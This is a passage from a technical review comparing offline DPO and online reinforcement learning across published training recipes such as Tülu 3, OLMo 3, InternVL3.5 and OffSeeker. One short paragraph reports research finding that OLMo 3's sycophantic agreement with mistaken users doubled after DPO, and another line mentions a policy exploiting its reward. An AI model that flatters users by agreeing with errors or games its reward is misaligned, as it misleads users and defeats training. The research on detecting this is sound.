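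### Choosing and rewriting prompts during training

Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, tracked the loss on the same 16 pairs over 30,000 training steps and found that their relative difficulty changed as the policy learned. Their method, SamS, trains a small network to choose which pairs in each batch to learn from. It favours pairs with a large margin, which are less likely to have a wrong label, and pairs whose chosen response still has a low probability under the policy. The researchers report length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates 5.5 to 8.4 points above those of the methods they compared it with. SamS selects from existing pairs and does not change their responses.

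Selecting prompts during online training can also reduce the number of responses generated. According to the overview in *MaPP* (2026), some methods generate responses to more prompts than they need and discard the uninformative ones, which wastes computation. Others predict each prompt's difficulty from earlier results and generate responses only for the prompts they select. Prediction uses less computation but can be wrong, especially when it is based on a few old samples.

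Selection can't add prompts that the set lacks. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, address this with eva, which rewrites prompts as training proceeds:

1. The policy answers each prompt several times, and a reward model scores the responses.
2. The program calculates the gap between the best response and the worst. In its online version, it uses the gap between the best and the average.
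3. It samples prompts in proportion to this gap.
4. A language model writes variations on those prompts, and the policy trains on the new set.

Eva raised Gemma-2-9B's win rate on Arena-Hard from 51.6% to 60.1% with DPO, where the prompts change between rounds, and from 52.6% to 62.4% with RLOO, where they change during training. Ordinary online training on six times as many human-written prompts gave results comparable to eva's. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from having more prompts, though with eva people don't have to write the extra ones.

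### Changing the images

Developers can change the images as well as the text when training an image-language model. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates new images from the policy's own hallucinations. At each step, LLaVA-1.5 writes 16 responses to a prompt, and a language model scores them against a reference answer. OViP keeps a pair of responses only if their scores differ by more than both a fixed minimum and twice the standard deviation of the 16 scores. If all the responses are poor, the reference answer becomes the chosen response.

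An image generator then draws a picture that matches the rejected response. If the policy wrongly mentioned two bats, the new picture might show two bats. As in OPA-DPO, an extra loss makes the chosen response more likely with the original image than with the new one.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Hallucination rate, Object HalBench | AMBER objects mentioned | LLaVA-Bench | General ability, total change |
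| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.4 | 50.0 | 57.2 | – |
| Offline DPO | 26.6 | 48.9 | 56.7 | −3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 27.1 | 48.7 | 56.4 | −3.0 |
| GRPO, two epochs | 35.0 | 51.2 | 58.7 | −3.8 |
| OViP, one epoch | 33.2 | 51.1 | 63.1 | +0.9 |
| OViP, two epochs | 29.5 | 51.6 | 60.9 | −1.0 |

The last column adds up the changes in accuracy on four tests. Offline DPO had the lowest hallucination rate in the table, but its descriptions mentioned fewer objects and it lost some general ability. OViP reduced hallucination less but avoided most of those losses. The table doesn't include plain online DPO, so it can't separate the effects of OViP's new images, filtering, reference answers and online sampling. GRPO also samples online and lost about as much general ability as offline DPO, so online sampling alone may not be enough to prevent that loss.

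Distorting an image takes less computation than generating a new one. In *NoisyRollout* (2025), a reinforcement learning method for visual reasoning, the policy writes half its responses from the original image and half from a noisy copy. If it answers correctly from one and wrongly from the other, it learns from the difference in reward which visual details matter. The noise fades to zero during training, so the later responses are fully on-policy. POVID also uses noisy images, but it always treats the response to the noisy image as the rejected one.

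NoisyRollout's benefit might come from the altered images or simply from more varied responses. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) tests which by keeping the same training procedure but adding the noise to the model's internal state at the start of the response instead of to the image. *PeRL* (2025) changes the order of the images in questions that have several. It also balances the training set by difficulty, because the original mix was so uneven that it made reinforcement learning inefficient and unstable.

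A changed image can be too similar to the original to be useful. *Learning More from Less* (2026) builds preference data from pairs of original and altered charts. GPT-5-mini rates how similar the two charts look, and the program drops the most similar pairs because the model may be unable to see the difference. Differences between responses can also be too obvious. Amirloo and colleagues tried using a weaker language model to insert errors into responses, and also tried marking the rejected responses with a sentence calling them incorrect. Models trained on either kind of data did worse, presumably because they could tell the responses apart without looking at the image.

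## What published training recipes do

Unlike researchers, who try to change one thing at a time, developers preparing a model for release change many things at once and keep whatever scores well. Their technical reports are therefore good evidence of what they chose, and sometimes of why, but seldom show which choice caused an improvement.

### Tülu 3: mostly other models' responses

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an early open recipe with three stages: SFT, offline DPO, and reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. To build the preference pairs, the developers collected responses to each prompt from four models picked at random from a pool, and GPT-4o rated the responses for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The chosen response was the one with the highest average rating, and the rejected response was picked at random from those rated lower.

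The developers also tested on-policy data on a single set of prompts. Average scores were higher when the SFT model wrote some of the responses than when other models wrote them all. But even in the pairs the developers called strictly on-policy, another model wrote one of the two responses, so they didn't test pairs written entirely by the SFT model. The final dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model has 271,409 pairs, and the developers label 19,444 of them (7%) as on-policy.

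Their tests of new prompts against prompts reused from SFT gave mixed results. With 100,000 prompts of each kind from the same sources, new prompts worked slightly better. With WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, reused prompts alone gave an average score of 62.3, and adding new ones lowered it to 61.6. More distinct prompts helped, but making six times as many pairs from the same prompts did not.

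Differences this small are a weak basis for choosing between options. When the developers repeated SFT with new seeds, the average varied by 0.3 points over five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model and by 2.6 points over three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model. The choice of annotator also made little difference, with labels from five language models leading to averages between 56.6 and 57.3. The developers picked GPT-4o partly because it was cheap, fast and easy to use.

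Compute also determined the choice of algorithm. PPO with a reward model scored slightly below DPO on the same prompts, but took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one. The developers had not tuned the reward model, so PPO might have done better with more work. They used DPO for preferences and kept PPO mainly for problems with checkable answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same order of training stages for a later family of models, with on-policy data in the DPO stage.

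### OLMo 3: pairs with a large gap in quality

The next generation dropped on-policy pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers a reasoning model, Think, which works through a problem at length before answering, and an ordinary chat model, Instruct. For Think's 200,000 preference pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The developers assumed the larger model's response was better, so no annotator compared the two. The older method needs a varied pool of models, and few open models showed their reasoning. About 83% of the prompts came from the fine-tuning data.

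The method rests on an idea called delta learning, that the gap in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is. A 7-billion-parameter development model had an average score of 70.3. Further fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered the score to 64.5, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9. The model could still learn from the contrast between responses even though the chosen ones were no longer good enough to imitate.

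The developers compared more kinds of pairs for Instruct. LiveCodeBench is a test of programming.

| Preference pairs | Average of nine tests | AlpacaEval | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 | 35.2 | 12.7 |
| Updated pool of models, judged by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 | 47.5 | 14.7 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 | 44.4 | 18.2 |
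| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 | 46.1 | 22.0 |
| Both of the last two kinds | 60.4 | 49.8 | 21.1 |

Better models and a better judge did not raise the average score. The developers think the new pool of responses was so good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. Making the rejected responses worse added two points.

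This result agrees with *What Matters in Data for DPO?* on AlpacaEval, the benchmark that paper used when it found that the quality of the rejected response made little difference. Worse rejected responses left OLMo 3's AlpacaEval score almost unchanged (47.5 before, 47.0 after) but raised its programming score by more than four points. This may be because a weak model's code fails in ways that are worth learning to avoid, while its conversation is only duller.

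### Offline first, then online

Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 all use offline DPO before online reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 also tested whether DPO still helped when reinforcement learning followed. The SFT model scored 70.1. DPO alone raised the score to 72.7, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone raised it to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1. These are single runs, and each reinforcement learning run used prompts filtered for its own starting model.

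*InternVL3.5* (2025) gives stronger evidence, from image-language models. After SFT, the models go through an offline stage called mixed preference optimisation, which uses only stored pairs, about 200,000 of them. "Mixed" refers to its combination of three losses: the DPO loss, a loss that scores each response separately, and the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The online stage then uses GSPO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO, on about 70,000 questions. Most are questions that models had answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time.

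The developers measured the average score on seven tests of visual reasoning and mathematics, along with the computing time:

| Training of InternVL3.5-8B | GPU hours | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | – | 53.6 |
| Offline | 300 | 56.3 |
| Online, one pass | 5,500 | 57.3 |
| Online, two passes | 11,000 | 58.2 |
| Offline, then online | 5,800 | 60.3 |

The offline stage gained 2.7 points, nearly three-quarters of the 3.7 gained from one online pass, in about a twentieth of the time. Combining the two gained 6.7 points, close to the 6.4-point sum of their separate gains. The 300 hours for the offline stage probably don't include generating the stored answers, but several models can share those.

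The pattern held across all eight model sizes, from 1 to 241 billion parameters, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The offline stage added 1.7 to 3.7 points, and the online stage added a further 2.9 to 9.6. But the online stage also used a different loss, extra questions and far more computation, so its larger gain doesn't measure the effect of fresh responses alone. The tests also provide little evidence about hallucination.

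*InternVL3.5* gives three reasons for this order. The policy can't exploit the reward during the offline stage, because the responses already exist. A stronger model then trains more stably online. The online stage also starts with better responses to learn from. Zhao and colleagues similarly write in their survey that responses from elsewhere can teach a model behaviour it doesn't yet reliably produce, while its own responses let training correct what it actually does. This also fits the earlier finding by Sun, Li and colleagues that Zephyr gained more from its own responses once it had trained on fixed pairs.

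Generating responses uses most of the compute in the online stage. Responses from OLMo 3's reasoning models averaged over 10,000 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model needed 20 machines for generation and eight for training, and the training machines spent 75% of their time waiting. In a typical run, a step took 1,000 seconds, but the training computation took only 125.

Online reinforcement learning can also undo some of DPO's gains. For the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, it raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 23.3 to 57.9, but lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 69.7 to 59.8. The AlpacaEval score fell even though the training prompts included general chat, with a language model judging the responses.

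### Recipes with no DPO stage

*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training image-language models with SFT, then distillation, then online reinforcement learning. In the distillation stage, smaller models first imitate a stronger model's responses. They then generate their own, and training brings their token probabilities closer to the stronger model's. This second step is on-policy but needs no preference pairs, and it gives feedback on every token rather than once per response. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the same order for a model that also handles audio and video.

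Qwen3-VL's developers chose some of the online prompts to provoke particular faults. They included tasks such as counting objects in pictures that defy expectation and reading complicated clock faces, where the model tends to rely on mistaken assumptions from SFT. They also collected prompts that often lead to repetition or language mixing, because these faults are too rare in ordinary training for the model to unlearn them efficiently.

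Feedback came from rules wherever a task had a definite answer. For other tasks, another Qwen model compared the response with a reference answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which reinforcement learning starts directly from the SFT model and uses only prompts whose answers a program can check. The developers wanted to avoid training a reward model because its errors could overwhelm the useful signal.

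### OffSeeker: when every sample costs money

Sampling is particularly slow and expensive for research agents, models that answer hard questions by searching the web over many steps. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried 50 steps of GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter agent. The searches cost about $350, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Large bursts of searches also risked hitting the search provider's limits, and runs are hard to repeat because the live web changes during training.

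OffSeeker was therefore trained offline. Training began with supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on 33,000 records of successful research by other models. The fine-tuned model then attempted each task several times, and a stronger language model scored the attempts. Each of the two best attempts at a task was paired with each of the two worst, giving four pairs, and DPO used about 21,000 such pairs. The responses were on-policy when DPO began, but no new ones were sampled as DPO went on.

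The table compares OffSeeker with agents that had online reinforcement learning. All six tests involve difficult questions, most of which require web searches.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OffSeeker-8B, before DPO | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker-8B, after DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
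| WebExplorer-8B, online | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| DeepDive-9B, before online training | – | 15.7 | 5.6 | – | 35.0 | – |
| DeepDive-9B, after | – | 15.1 | 6.3 | – | 38.0 | – |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, before online training | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 | – | – |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, after | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 | – | – |

OffSeeker beat WebExplorer, an online-trained agent of the same size, on three tests and lost to it on three, by up to 5.2 points. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues say OffSeeker rivals 30-billion-parameter agents trained online. This is true of some older ones, such as WebSailor-32B, which scored 25.5 on BrowseComp-ZH, but WebSailor-v2 scores much higher than OffSeeker.

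The gain from each agent's last training stage is more informative than its final score, because the agents started from different models and data. DPO added 1.0 to 3.9 points to OffSeeker's scores. Online training added 6.7 to 15.8 points to WebSailor-v2's scores, but changed DeepDive's by only −0.6 to +3.0 points. So online training can add much more than OffSeeker's DPO stage did, but it doesn't always. It would be fairer to compare that DPO stage with a full online run starting from OffSeeker's own SFT model.

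The saving is also smaller than it looks, because the paper puts OffSeeker's search costs at zero and leaves out the searches that produced the training data. Four attempts at each of at least 5,250 tasks comes to at least 21,000 attempts. Under the paper's assumptions for other agents (15 searches per attempt, at $1 per thousand searches), these would cost about $315, close to the price of the 50 GRPO steps. Developers pay this only once, unlike the GRPO cost, and Zhou, Zheng and colleagues released the pairs, so others can train on them without searching.

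### Checking and reusing a fixed dataset

A fixed dataset also lets developers inspect the pairs before training. OLMo 3's developers removed chosen responses that mentioned other companies' models or covered irrelevant topics, as well as prompts that overlapped with their tests. They also found that in a fifth of the pairs from the two Qwen models, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat, they kept only pairs in which the two responses differed by no more than 100 tokens. In online training, the pairs don't exist in advance, so a developer would have to correct the judge's length bias or filter each batch automatically.

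The length limit lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the developers preferred the shorter answers when they tried the model themselves. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with the limit scored higher than the one trained without it. The developers suggest that concise answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per response.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks how often OLMo 3 agrees with users who are wrong at different stages of its training. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. It was higher after training on the Qwen pairs alone than on the GPT-judged pairs alone. As the title indicates, pairs can have this effect even when their content has nothing to do with agreeing with users, so a person inspecting the data could easily miss the problem.

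Using the same dataset also does not guarantee the same result. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a first DPO run on OLMo 3's reasoning pairs that scored below the SFT model. Instella is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. A mechanism that balances the work among the experts had been left on during DPO, and 54% of tokens went to a different top expert than before. With the mechanism off, the figure was 5% and DPO improved the responses without harming reasoning, so the off-policy pairs had not caused the low score.

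### What a training library offers

*Diffusion-DPO* (2026), VeRL-Omni's guide to training image generators, describes one setting that switches between online training on live samples and offline training on stored pairs. Developers therefore don't have to write either training loop themselves. The loss is the same in both modes, and online training is the default.

The ready-made DPO example for Qwen3-Omni in verl-omni's documentation is offline, while the online example trains an image generator. The choice of judge may explain the difference. The online example rewards the generator for drawing the requested text legibly, which a program can check by reading the image, but a program can't check a free-form description of a photograph in the same way.

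The Qwen3-Omni example also freezes the image and audio encoders, so DPO can teach the model to make better use of their output but can't improve the encoders themselves. During training, the example reports the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly, which was 91% in the published run. Tang and colleagues found that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to how well a policy writes, which supports the documentation's advice to use a separate judge to compare the quality of responses.

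### Where practice departs from the experiments

| Recipe | Who wrote the offline pairs | Online stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 | Mostly other models | PPO |
| OLMo 3 Think | Two Qwen3 models | A variant of GRPO |
| InternVL3.5 | Stored answers shared between models | GSPO |
| Qwen3-VL | No offline preference stage | SAPO, another reinforcement learning method |
| Mellum 2 | No offline preference stage | A variant of GRPO |
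| OffSeeker | Its own SFT model | None |

Apart from Apertus 1.5, mentioned earlier, none of these recipes uses online DPO, although it did well in the controlled experiments. The other developers probably prefer reinforcement learning because they mostly train on problems with checkable answers. A checker marks each answer as right or wrong, and GRPO can learn from all 16 marked answers to a question, while DPO first has to turn them into pairs. Scores don't explain the preference, since Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well on mathematics.

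OLMo 3 and, for the most part, Tülu 3 depart further from the evidence by relying on pairs written by other models, when most experiments favour the policy's own responses. *CroCo* reports that DPO on pairs written by a different model, Aya-3B, improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points and often not at all, whereas pairs written by EuroLLM itself helped in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the difference to who wrote the responses rather than to their quality. But Aya-3B is a third of EuroLLM's size, so weaker chosen responses could be part of the cause.

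OLMo 3's chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B, a much stronger model that scored 83.2, compared with 70.3 for the model in training. The rejected responses came from a model that scored 35.1. Such a wide gap between chosen and rejected responses may make up for the fact that the model in training wrote neither. The online stage that follows also trains the model on its own responses, so the offline pairs don't have to. OLMo 3's own responses might still have worked better, but the developers' comparisons of preference data don't include pairs that the model wrote itself.
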